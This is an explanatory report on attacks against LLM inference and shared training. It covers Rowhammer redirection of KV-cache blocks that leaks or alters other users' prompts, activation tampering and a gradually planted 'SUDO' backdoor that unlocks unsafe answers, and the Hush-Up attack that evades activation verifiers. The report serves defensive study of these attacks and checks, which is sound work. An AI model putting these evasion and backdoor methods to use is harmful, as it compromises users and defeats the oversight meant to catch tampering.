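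### Sending a request to the wrong block

BlockJack, which Wang and colleagues described in November 2026, changes the block table rather than the cached keys and values. Each entry in the table is a block's number, stored as 32 bits, so flipping one bit can turn it into another block's number. For example, 5 is 0101 in binary, and flipping its first digit gives 1101, or 13. The server then reads block 13 instead of block 5 and uses its contents as though they belonged to the request.

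The attacker doesn't need to work out how a changed number will affect the model, because the other block already contains meaningful text in the form of keys and values. Whose entry they change determines what happens:

- If the attacker's entry points to the victim's block, the victim's private text can appear in the attacker's answer.
- If the victim's entry points to the attacker's block, the model answers the victim on the basis of the attacker's text.

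Wang and colleagues first overwrote table entries in software. In one test, the victim asked how to treat stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asked about flu. After the change, the model's reply to the attacker included condolences about their lung cancer and discussed surgery and chemotherapy. Changing one entry was enough to expose the victim's text in all seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families.

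The result depends on which of the victim's blocks the attacker's request is pointed to. When that block held only chat formatting, the answer was just the word "I". The attacker's and victim's requests also have to be active at the same time.

The attacker therefore has to predict which block will hold the victim's text. This is fairly easy on a newly started vLLM server, which assigns block numbers in order. The attacker can work out where the text will go from the service's prompt format, and can send filler requests to shift the numbers. Prediction becomes harder as the server reuses blocks, and the method fails once the server has used every block. After that, a flip might expose or alter a stranger's conversation, or do nothing useful. A busy server would presumably have used every block for most of the time it is running.

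The same attack worked in software on two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar. SGLang keeps a separate entry for each token. In one SGLang configuration, changing a single entry still redirected 16 tokens, but in another, the researchers had to change eight entries to expose the victim's diagnosis.

### Changing medical advice

To measure the effect on victims, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from real messages patients had sent to an online medical service. In each, the attacker asked about the same complaint as the victim but described a harmless cause. One victim reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The model would normally tell them to seek medical attention immediately. After the redirection, it suggested that the pain might be related to food and stress, which only the attacker had mentioned, and recommended a routine appointment.

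Five language models acted as judges and compared the answers before and after the change. Wang and colleagues counted a new answer as a covert downgrade if it recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the victim's question. This happened in 5.2% to 41.1% of cases, depending on the model giving the advice and the model judging it. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges' ratings often differed. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 5.2% with one judge and 31.9% with another.

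Most downgrades lowered the urgency by one step on a four-step scale from emergency to benign. Downgrades were about as common when the attacker asked about a different complaint, but the share of answers that fitted the victim's question was 11 to 19 percentage points lower, so the victim would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

This gives the attacker much more control than flipping a bit in a cached value. They can choose the false context in ordinary words, though they still can't dictate the answer.

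### How realistic were the physical trials?

Wang and colleagues also carried out BlockJack with real Rowhammer flips. They tried each version of the attack ten times, with a limit of 90 minutes per attempt. Disclosure succeeded three times and alteration eight times. During these attempts, they hammered the memory 142 times while the requests were active, typically for about 15 seconds. In 70 cases the table entry changed to the intended number, and in 60 of those the expected text appeared in the answer.

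The trials show that a real flip can redirect a request, but the researchers had several advantages that an attacker would probably lack:

- The target was an old desktop computer with one DDR4 memory module, on a platform they already knew to be vulnerable.
- The computer ran vLLM on its main processor instead of a GPU, so the block table was in ordinary memory.
- They used a kernel module, which takes administrator rights to install, to place the table on a vulnerable part of the memory.
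- They paused vLLM while they hammered, because it was competing with their program for access to the memory.

The researchers also launched a fresh server for each attempt and sent both the victim's and the attacker's requests themselves, which made the block numbers predictable.

The kernel module was the most important of these aids. Someone who can install one already controls the computer, so they could read prompts or rewrite answers without Rowhammer. The researchers also tried to place the table without the module and succeeded in 36 of 302 tries (about 12%), so an attacker would need about eight tries on average. Each try took several minutes, and each failure meant restarting the server, which an ordinary customer can't do. Wang and colleagues suggest that services that start vLLM only when a request arrives would give an attacker a predictable moment to act, but they didn't test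 this.

The pause may be easier to replace. Other researchers have slowed a victim's program during a Rowhammer attack, and larger models leave more time between reads of the table.

The results don't apply directly to GPU servers. By default, recent versions of vLLM keep the table in the GPU's memory for most models, so an attacker would need to flip bits there. An older component of vLLM keeps the table in ordinary memory, where it is exposed to better-established attacks, and copies it to the GPU before each pass. Servers often have error-correcting memory, which would normally repair the single flip that BlockJack needs.

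Many attackers who could flip bits in ordinary memory could also take over the computer through its page tables. BlockJack makes the most sense where the operator has protected the page tables but not the block table.

### Which checks catch these faults?

Weights don't change while a model is answering requests, so an operator can periodically compare the weights in memory with the original copy or reload them. Coalson and colleagues tested a defence that takes less computation: forcing each weight back into its layer's original range. This reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 10%, but an attacker who chose only flips that kept weights within that range raised it to 70%.

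For shared blocks, Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum. The server computes a hash of each block's keys and values when it caches the block, then computes it again before every reuse. If the hashes don't match, it discards and recomputes the block. This caught all 120 flips in their test and raised no false alarms over 3,000 normal requests. A flip that occurs just after a check could still affect one batch of requests.

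The checksum caused no measurable slowdown, but the test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. With a separate GPU, the server would have to copy about 2.25 MiB from the GPU for each block it checked, or 13.5 MiB each time a request reused the six blocks in this system prompt. A busy service might need to compute the checksums on the GPU itself.

Such a checksum wouldn't stop BlockJack, because every block still contains the correct keys and values. The server needs to check that it is reading the right block. vLLM's patch does this with assignment validation. The server keeps a separate record of the blocks assigned to each request, compares the block table with this record before using the cache, and rejects any mismatch. An attacker would have to make matching changes to the table and the record to pass the check.

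Wang and colleagues tested this patch and a similar one for Sonar. Both rejected the corrupted entries and let normal requests through, with some slowdown. An operator could instead run a separate copy of the server for each group of customers, but would lose much of the efficiency gained from batching requests and sharing the cache.

vLLM's maintainers treated the two reports differently. In April 2026 they declined Yamamoto and Matsuura's report and proposed patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. In September they confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability within a week. Yamamoto and Matsuura have since raised their own severity score for the shared-block flaw from 1.8 to 5.3 out of 10. The new score reflects that another customer's program could cause the flip without physical access, and that flipping a high exponent bit could make the service unusable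 for everyone with the same system prompt.

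## Can a participant in shared training tamper with activations?

A participant in shared training can alter the activations they send to other machines. The effect can last after the participant leaves, because the other machines train on what they receive. Researchers have used such changes to plant hidden behaviour in image and financial models, and to ruin the training of language models. In the most successful backdoor attack on a jointly trained language model, the attacker instead changes the weights of their own layers, which indirectly changes the activations.

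### How a change reaches the weights

Training repeats one cycle thousands of times. Activations flow forward through the layers, as they do when a model answers a prompt. The machine at the end compares the output with the correct answer and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model was. Gradients then flow backward through the layers, and each machine uses them to adjust its weights. For a weight matrix *W* that multiplies an activation *h*, the basic adjustment is

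$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, g\, h^\top$$

where *g* is the gradient arriving from the layers above and η is a small number that sets the step size. Because *h* is part of the formula, a machine that receives altered activations will adjust its weights wrongly even if its owner is honest. At inference, an altered hidden state usually spoils one answer. In training, it can affect everyone who later uses the model.

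A participant can also alter the gradients they send back, but this affects less of the model. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues explain in *SENTINEL* (2026) that a false gradient affects only the layers below it, while a false activation affects every layer above it and, through the loss, the gradients of the whole model.

### Split learning

In split learning, clients train a model together with a server without handing over their raw data. As in split inference, the client runs the first layers and the server runs the rest. In the simplest version, the client sends the correct answers, called labels, along with its activations so the server can calculate the loss.

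That version gives little privacy for language models. The correct answer at each position is the next token, so the labels contain the client's text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, therefore stress the value of a U-shaped split, in which the client also runs the last layers and keeps the labels. Activations and gradients then cross the network twice in each cycle.

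Clients often take turns, each passing its updated layers to the next, so honest clients can unknowingly build on layers that someone has manipulated. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason backdoors persist through many rounds.

Companies that hold different information about the same people can also train a model together, an arrangement called vertical split learning. A bank might hold customers' credit records and the training labels, while an online shop holds their purchases. The shop turns each customer's purchases into a vector of activations, and the bank's server combines the vector with the bank's data to predict whether the customer will repay a loan.

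### Clients that alter what they send

A malicious client can poison its training data or directly change the activations it uploads (*ProtoGuard-SL*, 2026). *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the second approach in vertical split learning. The attacker wants the server to give a chosen answer, such as "will repay", whenever the uploaded vector contains a secret pattern.

The attacker doesn't have the labels, so they first work out which training examples belong to the chosen class. They start with one example they know belongs to it and upload its vector in place of another example's. If the server sends back a small gradient, the other example probably belongs to the same class. The attacker then adds the pattern to the vectors of examples in that class, and the server learns to associate the pattern with the class. After training, adding the pattern to any customer's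 vector should produce the chosen answer.

Bai and colleagues found that altering 1% of the examples was enough for an average success rate above 90%. They tested four image datasets and two financial ones, but no language models.

*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) replaces the whole uploaded vector with a fixed trigger vector instead of adding a pattern. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time on four classification datasets, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

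Lying about a customer's purchases is easier for a dishonest shop, but the bank's own data might still show that the customer is a bad risk. The trigger vector is more powerful because it produces the chosen answer regardless of the bank's data.

### Servers that alter what they receive

In split learning, a malicious server can replace the activations that honest clients upload. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, 2023) trained a small network to convert normal activations into those of a backdoored model, and placed it between the clients' layers and the server's. They hoped the resulting gradients would plant the backdoor in the clients' layers too.

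The attack mostly failed in tests on three sets of small images. Its best result was 100% success on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but it had little success in most other cases, especially when clients held more of the layers. The tests used a large trigger and many poisoned examples, so a subtler version would probably do worse.

Liu and colleagues describe a later attack, IBAS, in which the server uses a little public data to imitate the clients' layers. The server then replaces some uploaded activations with poisoned ones from the imitation and changes the matching labels, so the attack requires a server that holds the labels.

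The server has a simpler option because it controls most of the layers. In *Dullahan*, by Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024), the server trains honestly and records the activations it receives. When training ends, it modifies its own layers so that the trigger leads to the chosen answer. The clients receive no altered activations or gradients during training, so checking those messages would not reveal the attack.

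### Training by strangers

Volunteers can also divide a large language model between them for training, as they do for inference in Petals. This is called pipeline parallelism, and each worker's group of layers is called a stage. In SWARM, a system designed for unreliable machines connected over the internet, several workers can hold copies of the same stage and process different batches of text.

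Sabotaging this kind of training is easy. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages of eight workers each. In the stages under attack, a quarter of the workers were malicious. Without tampering, the loss after 5,000 steps was 3.82, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct next token. When the malicious workers sent random numbers as activations, the loss was 7.78, which lowers that probability to about 0.04%.

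Sending zeros was even more damaging, and it requires no computation. A worker who wanted to be paid without doing the work could therefore cause as much harm as a saboteur. But the organisers would soon notice that the model wasn't learning, and could go back to an earlier copy.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

In April 2026, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that one worker could do lasting damage without disrupting training. They split the 16 layers of Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, into four equal stages. The participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage, so they never saw the prompts or answers as text.

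The attacker prepares in advance on their own copy of the model. They freeze the other three stages and train the second to make the model answer harmful requests when the prompt ends with the word "SUDO", and to respond safely otherwise. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives the change that creates the backdoor:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

During the shared training, the attacker adds a tenth of this change to their stage every 25 steps:

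$$\theta_{\text{stage 2}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{stage 2}} + 0.1\,\Delta$$

The whole change is in place after ten additions, at step 250 of 750, so the attacker can follow the rules for the remaining 500 steps.

The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful prompts containing the trigger, according to an automated judge. Even without the attack, the same fine-tuning led to unsafe answers about 20% of the time, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. The attack barely affected how well the model learned the finance task. Adding the whole change at the start caused a large spike in the loss, which an organiser could easily spot.

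Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model 500 steps of safety training. This erased the backdoor that had been added all at once, but the gradual one still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts. The learning rate was only a tenth of that used for fine-tuning, so stronger safety training might remove more. But Gensyn, where some of the researchers work, warns in its summary *Backdoor in the Middle* that such backdoors are hard to erase because the organisers wouldn't know the trigger.

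The attacker has to know the original model and which layers they will hold. The original model is easy to find out in open training. If they don't know the layers in advance, they could prepare a separate change for every possible stage. The experiment covered one small model and one way of dividing it, so the success rate for larger models is uncertain.

### Changing a stage or changing its messages

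Ersoy and colleagues' attacker uses malicious weights and sends exactly the activations those weights produce. This has two advantages over altering activations in transit.

The altered weights become part of the finished model, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the other stages learning anything. An attacker who changes only the messages has to keep changing them until the other stages learn the intended behaviour, and later training may weaken it.

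A worker's activations are also harder to check during training than during inference. During inference, a checker can compare them with those from a trusted copy of the same layers, but in training the weights change at every step. If the checker uses the worker's current weights, the activations will match even if the worker has tampered with those weights, so the checker also has to verify how the worker arrived at them.

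| Attack | Attacker | What they change | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Client | Activations it uploads | Four image and two financial datasets |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Server | Activations it receives | Three image datasets |
| Pu and colleagues | Server | Its own layers, after training | Three classification datasets |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Worker in the middle | Its own layers, during training | A language model with 1 billion parameters |

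### Watching for unusual activations

SENTINEL, Dolatabadi and colleagues' defence, places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. A verifier doesn't repeat the workers' computation. It keeps a running average of the activations from each stage and looks for workers whose output is too far from it:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average activation from all the workers at that stage at step *t*. The most recent ten steps make up about 65% of *m*, so *m* follows normal changes in the model but reacts slowly to a sudden one. The verifier measures the distance in four ways, including how many values have the opposite sign, and flags a worker that exceeds the limit on any of them. It normally bans a worker after five violations. It checks gradients in the same way.

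Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines the share of banned workers who were malicious with the share of malicious workers who were banned. They report scores consistently above 90%, but their detailed results vary more. The table gives examples from the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Tampering | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
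| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Random noise added to activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 88% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Signs flipped in 1% of gradient values | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL missed some gradient attacks completely, but these did much less damage. When attackers used a mixture of methods, its F1 score was between 87% and 90%. On one dataset, the rates are consistent with SENTINEL catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly banning seven honest workers. Its F1 score was about 80% with a 4-billion-parameter model. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, only 37.5% of the workers SENTINEL banned were malicious.

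Having a second worker repeat every computation would catch all these attacks but halve the speed of training. SENTINEL avoids that slowdown by making several assumptions. Honest workers must do the first 1,000 steps alone so that the verifiers can learn what is normal. The organisers must run the verifiers and trust whoever holds the first and last layers. Most workers at each stage must also be honest.

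Assigning workers to stages at random helps with the last requirement only if there are many of them. For *p* stages with *d* workers each, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious workers is at most

$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}$$

With 16 stages of eight workers, as in the main test, this limit is negative at 95% confidence, so the proof offers no assurance. With 100 workers per stage, the proof holds even if up to about a third of them are malicious.

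SENTINEL is designed to stop sabotage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave backdoors outside its scope. They prove that tampering too small to detect can have only a limited effect on training, but this doesn't rule out a backdoor, which barely affects ordinary performance. Neither they nor Ersoy and colleagues tested SENTINEL against the "SUDO" attack. A running average might not distinguish the attack's small, repeated additions from normal learning. But the attacker in the SUDO study held the only copy of a stage. If seven honest workers held the same stage, the attacker's activations might stand out from theirs.

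### Making clients prove that they checked their layers

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) addresses split learning in which clients take turns. Each client receives three recent versions of the client-side layers, trains a new one, and gives all four a risk score. The score measures broad patterns in how the weights changed, because a backdoor has to override behaviour the model has already learned. The client discards the riskiest version and passes the other three to the next client, marking the safest as the starting point.

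A malicious client would prefer to skip this check, which will probably remove its backdoor. ZORRO therefore requires clients to prove that they ran it. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it. The server and the next client both verify the proof, and a client that fails to produce a valid one risks exclusion.

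Sheybani and colleagues tested ZORRO on five image datasets and one table of forest data. On all except MNIST, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to less than 6% of inputs containing the trigger, compared with 87% to 100% without a defence. On MNIST the figure was 37%, although ZORRO had removed every poisoned version it could. The researchers attribute this to one of three runs, in which a clean model happened to associate the trigger with the attacker's answer.

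The proof took less than 10 seconds for clients holding 1 million parameters. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 200 million, so the method may be too slow for language models unless clients train only a small set of extra weights. The proof also shows only that the client checked its layers for signs of poisoning. A client could still pass the check and upload false activations, as in VILLAIN.

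### Who trains models this way?

The clearest commercial use of vertical split learning is among companies that share customers. Bai and colleagues report that banks and advertisers use vertical federated learning, which includes vertical split learning, and that the Chinese bank WeBank leads an open-source project that supports vertical federated learning. VILLAIN is therefore plausible in business, but the participants usually know each other and have contracts. A company caught manipulating a partner's credit model could face legal action, but that threat would not deter an intruder on the company's servers.

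The main reason to train a language model with strangers is cost. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that people could pool underused graphics cards and receive payment for their contributions. Their most realistic test used SWARM on 128 rented Amazon machines, with the researchers playing the attackers. The test shows that SENTINEL can run in a distributed system, but it doesn't measure how often real participants cheat.

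Petals already lets strangers take part in fine-tuning, but its users keep only the input vectors they train. A malicious worker could corrupt those vectors by sending false activations or gradients. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor would stay in the worker's own layers, which users don't keep. The researchers leave adapting it to this kind of training for future work.

The backdoor is a greater concern when a group publishes the finished model or uses it in a public service, because the trigger could still work long after the attacker has left. A worker who holds one stage has few other ways to plant a backdoor, since they can't change the training data or the rest of the model. An organiser who can't verify every stage could limit the training to known participants, or keep at least one trusted copy of each stage to compare with the others.

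## Can tampering be caught by recomputing activations?

Recomputing activations can catch large changes, such as a different model or a hidden instruction, and usually takes much less time than producing the original answer. It is less reliable against small, carefully chosen changes, because honest machines compute slightly different activations from the same input and a verifier has to accept those differences. In November 2026, researchers showed that one worker in a model split across machines could silence the model with changes no larger than these. The verifiers they tested often detected a problem but rarely identified the worker responsible.

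### How replay verification works

Suppose a customer pays an inference provider to run an open model. Replay verification then takes four steps:

1. The provider generates the answer and saves some of the activations, or a short fingerprint calculated from them.
2. It sends the fingerprint with the answer, before it knows whether anyone will check.
3. A verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model.
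4. The verifier compares its own activations with the provider's and accepts the answer if the difference is below a threshold.

The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process every token in one prefill pass instead of generating them one at a time. *DiFR* reports that prefill throughput is three to five times decode throughput in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted machines around the world, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The speed advantage is probably largest when a provider handles few requests at once, because the processor then spends most of its time during generation fetching weights from memory.

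The verifier also doesn't have to check every answer. In *INTELLECT-2*, providers earned rewards for valid work and incurred penalties for invalid work, without knowing which batches the verifier would pick. Because the verifier replays real requests, selective tampering is riskier than with the test requests proposed for Petals. A small sample could still miss the requests that were tampered with.

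Replay can reveal bit flips and corrupted cache blocks as well as deliberate changes by a worker, since the verifier recomputes everything from the text. It can't reveal an architectural backdoor in a downloaded model if the verifier's copy contains the same backdoor. Customers can't replay a closed model because they don't have its weights, but the company that owns it can check its own servers. The verifier also has to read the prompt and answer, which is a problem for anyone who split the model to keep that text private.

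### Why do honest machines disagree?

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

A graphics processor adds up thousands of products for each value in a hidden state, in an order that depends on the type of card, the software and how many other requests are in the batch. Changing the order usually changes the result only slightly, but this can change which token scores highest, and the text then diverges. *DiFR* cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always picked its most likely next token.

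Shi and colleagues measure the disagreement between two machines, *a* and *b*, as a relative distance:

$$d = \frac{\lVert h^{(b)} - h^{(a)} \rVert}{\lVert h^{(a)} \rVert}$$

The bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If machine *a* computes (3, 4) and machine *b* computes (3.03, 3.96), the difference is (0.03, −0.04), which has length 0.05. Machine *a*'s vector has length 5, so the relative distance is 1%.

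Activations from two data-centre cards, an A100 and an H100, were compared a fifth of the way through the layers of three recent open models. For 90% of the prompts, the distance between the two cards' activations was at most 0.38% for Gemma-4-31B, 0.46% for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.88% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. A verifier with a threshold well below these values would often accuse honest workers, but any higher threshold leaves an attacker some room to tamper undetected.

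### Fingerprints of activations

Sending full activations to the verifier would use too much bandwidth. For Llama-3.1-8B, one hidden state per token takes 262 KB for every 32 tokens of the answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes by taking the hidden state after the last layer once every 32 tokens and keeping only its 128 largest values.

Rounding affects large values the least. In a comparison of 2,000 answers, the exponents of the 128 largest values matched 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values. To save space, TOPLOC treats each of the 128 values and its position in the vector as a point, and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through these points. The verifier finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents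 differ, or if the mantissas differ too much.

Ong and colleagues found at most 28 mismatched exponents between unaltered runs on different GPUs and software. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement caused at least 95, and a different model caused at least 125. The check classified every run correctly. The tests covered changed models, prompts and number formats, but not steering vectors.

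The researchers expect slight fine-tuning and small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. They also warn that customers might abuse the check by searching for unusually unstable prompts that make an honest provider fail it.

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, makes its fingerprint by multiplying the hidden state *h* by a random matrix:

$$f = Ph$$

If *P* has eight rows, it reduces a hidden state of 4,096 values to a fingerprint of eight numbers. The provider and verifier both generate *P* from a shared random seed. Projections like this roughly preserve distances, so similar hidden states have similar fingerprints.

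Activation-DiFR could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly using only two tokens. It could also detect a subtler change, storing the KV cache in 8 bits. When both parties ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same type of GPU, near-perfect detection took 0.375 bytes per token, half of what TOPLOC needed. When the provider ran a larger Qwen model on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, honest results varied more, so detection took 30 bytes per token, compared with 54 for TOPLOC.

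### What does a matching fingerprint prove?

A matching fingerprint shows that the agreed model produces those activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could steer the model, save the answer, run the unmodified model over that answer in one prefill pass, and send the fingerprint from that pass. *DiFR* describes such fingerprints as proof that someone can reconstruct the activations, not that the text is authentic. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for a provider that writes its answers with a cheaper model.

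The extra pass offsets some of the savings from using a cheaper model, but it is a small expense for a provider that wants to influence what its customers read. Activation fingerprints alone are therefore weak evidence that the provider isn't deliberately steering the model. They are better at revealing faults the provider doesn't know about, or an intruder who can change the activations but not the fingerprints.

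To close the gap, the verifier has to check how the provider chose each token. The other method in *DiFR*, Token-DiFR, does this by fixing the randomness. Many servers pick a token by adding a random number to every score in the vocabulary and taking the highest total. If the customer sets the random seed, the verifier can generate the same numbers and work out which token should have won. It then measures how far the provider's token fell short:

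$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_p + T g_p)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's score, *g* is its random number, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness matters. The verifier's choice is *v* and the provider's is *p*. If they agree, δ is zero.

Honest runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens, so a steered model could probably change little of its output without being detected. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights reliably. The researchers also simulated a fault that affected only 1% of tokens, which is closer to selective tampering, and Token-DiFR detected it in Llama-3.1-8B. With the larger Qwen model, averaging the scores hid some versions of the fault, so the researchers had to give more weight to rare, large deviations.

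This check works on ordinary traffic only if the provider lets customers set the seed. Anyone can test an open model without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, but a dishonest provider could tamper only at other temperatures.

### Tracing a mismatch to its source

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace a disputed answer to a single mathematical operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The model's owner first publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations. The owner also runs sample inputs on several types of GPU, records how much each operation's output varies, and sets that operation's tolerance at three times the recorded variation.

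The provider posts its answer with a deposit, and anyone can challenge it for a limited time. A challenger reruns the model. If its result differs too much from the provider's, the provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the values passing between them. The challenger picks the earliest part whose output is outside the tolerance, and the provider divides that part again. If each round halves the computation, it takes 13 rounds to narrow about 5,000 operations to one. At that point, both sides accept the operation's input and dispute only its output.

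A formula for the worst possible rounding error can settle obvious cases. For the rest, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured tolerance. Normal answers took 0.3% longer. A dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model, in addition to the rerun that revealed the problem.

Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system by optimising small changes throughout three models to make them choose a different word or label. None of the attacks succeeded under the measured tolerances, even when the tolerances were tripled again, and none of 1,000 untampered runs was flagged. When the check used only the worst-case formula, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

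The deposit deters cheating for profit. If a provider saves $1 by cheating and has a 5% chance of being caught and losing its deposit, a deposit of more than $20 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Deterring a saboteur who doesn't care about the money would take something else.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses models split among many workers. Each worker commits to its hidden states with a Merkle root, a single hash computed from a long list of values that lets the worker later prove what any one of them was. A coordinator keeps the hidden states themselves. Verifiers then rerun each group of layers separately, starting from the input its worker received.

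The design also has to stop lazy verifiers, who could approve everything without doing the work. Verifiers commit to their own results before a random draw decides which values they must reveal. Workers also receive verification tasks in the same form as ordinary requests, so they can't easily tell the two apart. The scheme assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest.

If a fault puts a fraction $\alpha$ of the values outside the tolerance, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. When 5% of the values are outside the tolerance, about 135 samples give a 99.9% chance of catching one. More samples don't help when every value is within the tolerance.

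The VeriLLM tests used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Even between an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA card, 1,240 of the 3,584 values in a hidden state were identical. When the NVIDIA card ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 were. The system caught at least 99.8% of attempts to cheat by compressing the model, stopping early, forging the output or skipping verification. Wang and colleagues report a verification overhead of about 1% of inference, but in their detailed timings the verifiers' pass took 33 milliseconds and generation took 1,278, a ratio closer to 3%.

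### Silencing a model within the tolerance

None of those four kinds of cheating involves choosing the smallest change that would do damage. Shi and colleagues tested such an attack, called Hush-Up, in November 2026. They divided each of the three models mentioned above among five workers, as in Petals, and made the first worker malicious. During prefill, this worker could change the prompt's hidden states by no more than they differed between two honest cards, which was 0.38% to 0.88%.

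Within that limit, the worker uses gradients to find the change that most increases the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends the model's output. Some models begin every answer with a fixed header and are hard to stop before it, so the attack targets the position just after the header.

The researchers tested the models on 30 problems each in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Without the attack, the models succeeded on 71% to 98% of attempts, depending on the model and task. Under attack, the success rate was at most 10% for every combination of model and task, and zero for four of the nine. About 92% of the attacked answers ended within 30 tokens. Some of Gemma's answers instead continued with repeated words or a mixture of languages.

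Random changes of the same size never stopped an answer early, and scores stayed within about 5 percentage points of normal. An operator who checked only that a model tolerates ordinary rounding differences would wrongly conclude that changes of this size are harmless.

The attack also worked from each of the other four positions, and changes prepared on one type of card worked on others. But the attacker needs the weights of the whole model, which limits the attack mostly to open models. The worker also has to calculate a new change for each prompt. The study allowed up to 400 optimisation steps for this, each with passes through all the later layers. A worker slowed by these calculations might lose requests in a network like Petals, where clients favour fast machines.

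Hush-Up only stops the model from answering. The study didn't test whether an attacker could elicit harmful text or plant a false claim within the same limit. A user who receives an empty answer will probably notice and try again.

### Detection without attribution

A retry may go through the same worker, so the network must also identify which worker to exclude. Shi and colleagues tested four verifiers: TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR, TAO and SENTINEL, the monitoring system for shared training described earlier. They gave each verifier the attacker's location and tested only whether its check there would fail. The table shows how often each verifier accepted the attacked runs as normal and how often it correctly attributed the tampering to the attacker.

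| Verifier | Accepted, Qwen | Accepted, Muse | Accepted, Gemma | Blamed the right worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 52% | 100% | 0% | Never |
| Activation-DiFR | 1% | 1% | 0% | Never |
| TAO | 4% | 52% | 0% | Always on Gemma, otherwise never |
| SENTINEL | 4% | 98% | 32% | 6% on Gemma, otherwise never |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the verifier never identified the culprit. Activation-DiFR rejected nearly every attacked run but never identified the right worker. The attacker's change starts within the tolerance and grows as honest workers process it, so by the time it is large enough to detect, it is in an honest worker's output. In a network that confiscates deposits, that worker could lose money because of the attacker's change.

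SENTINEL's rejections are weak evidence of tampering here because it also rejected 88% of honest runs on Qwen and 71% on Gemma. The researchers had adapted it from training to inference, so these rates are also weak evidence of how well it works in training.

The Gemma results show that the distribution of a change matters as well as its total size. In Gemma, 1% of the positions in the hidden states accounted for about 87% of the squared difference in honest runs on different cards, compared with 15% in Muse. A change spread over many positions could therefore match the honest total and still look unusual. TAO checks how errors are distributed, which would explain why it caught the attack on Gemma. But it also flagged the first worker in about half of the runs with harmless random changes, and its success rate ranged from 30% to 100% when another worker was the attacker. An attacker who knew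 about the check could try to imitate the distribution of honest differences as well as their total size.

Attribution matters much less when one provider runs the whole model, because there is only one company to blame if a replay shows that the answer is wrong. Hush-Up is mainly a problem for networks that split a model between strangers.

### Why small errors can add up

*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that the final answer may not be almost correct even if every layer is. The proof starts with any network of a simple type and adds spare channels, which hold extra values that are always zero in an honest run. Each middle layer multiplies these values by a number *g*, and the last layer adds them to the output with weight *M*. Because the extra values stay zero in an honest run, the new network gives exactly the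 same answers as the original.

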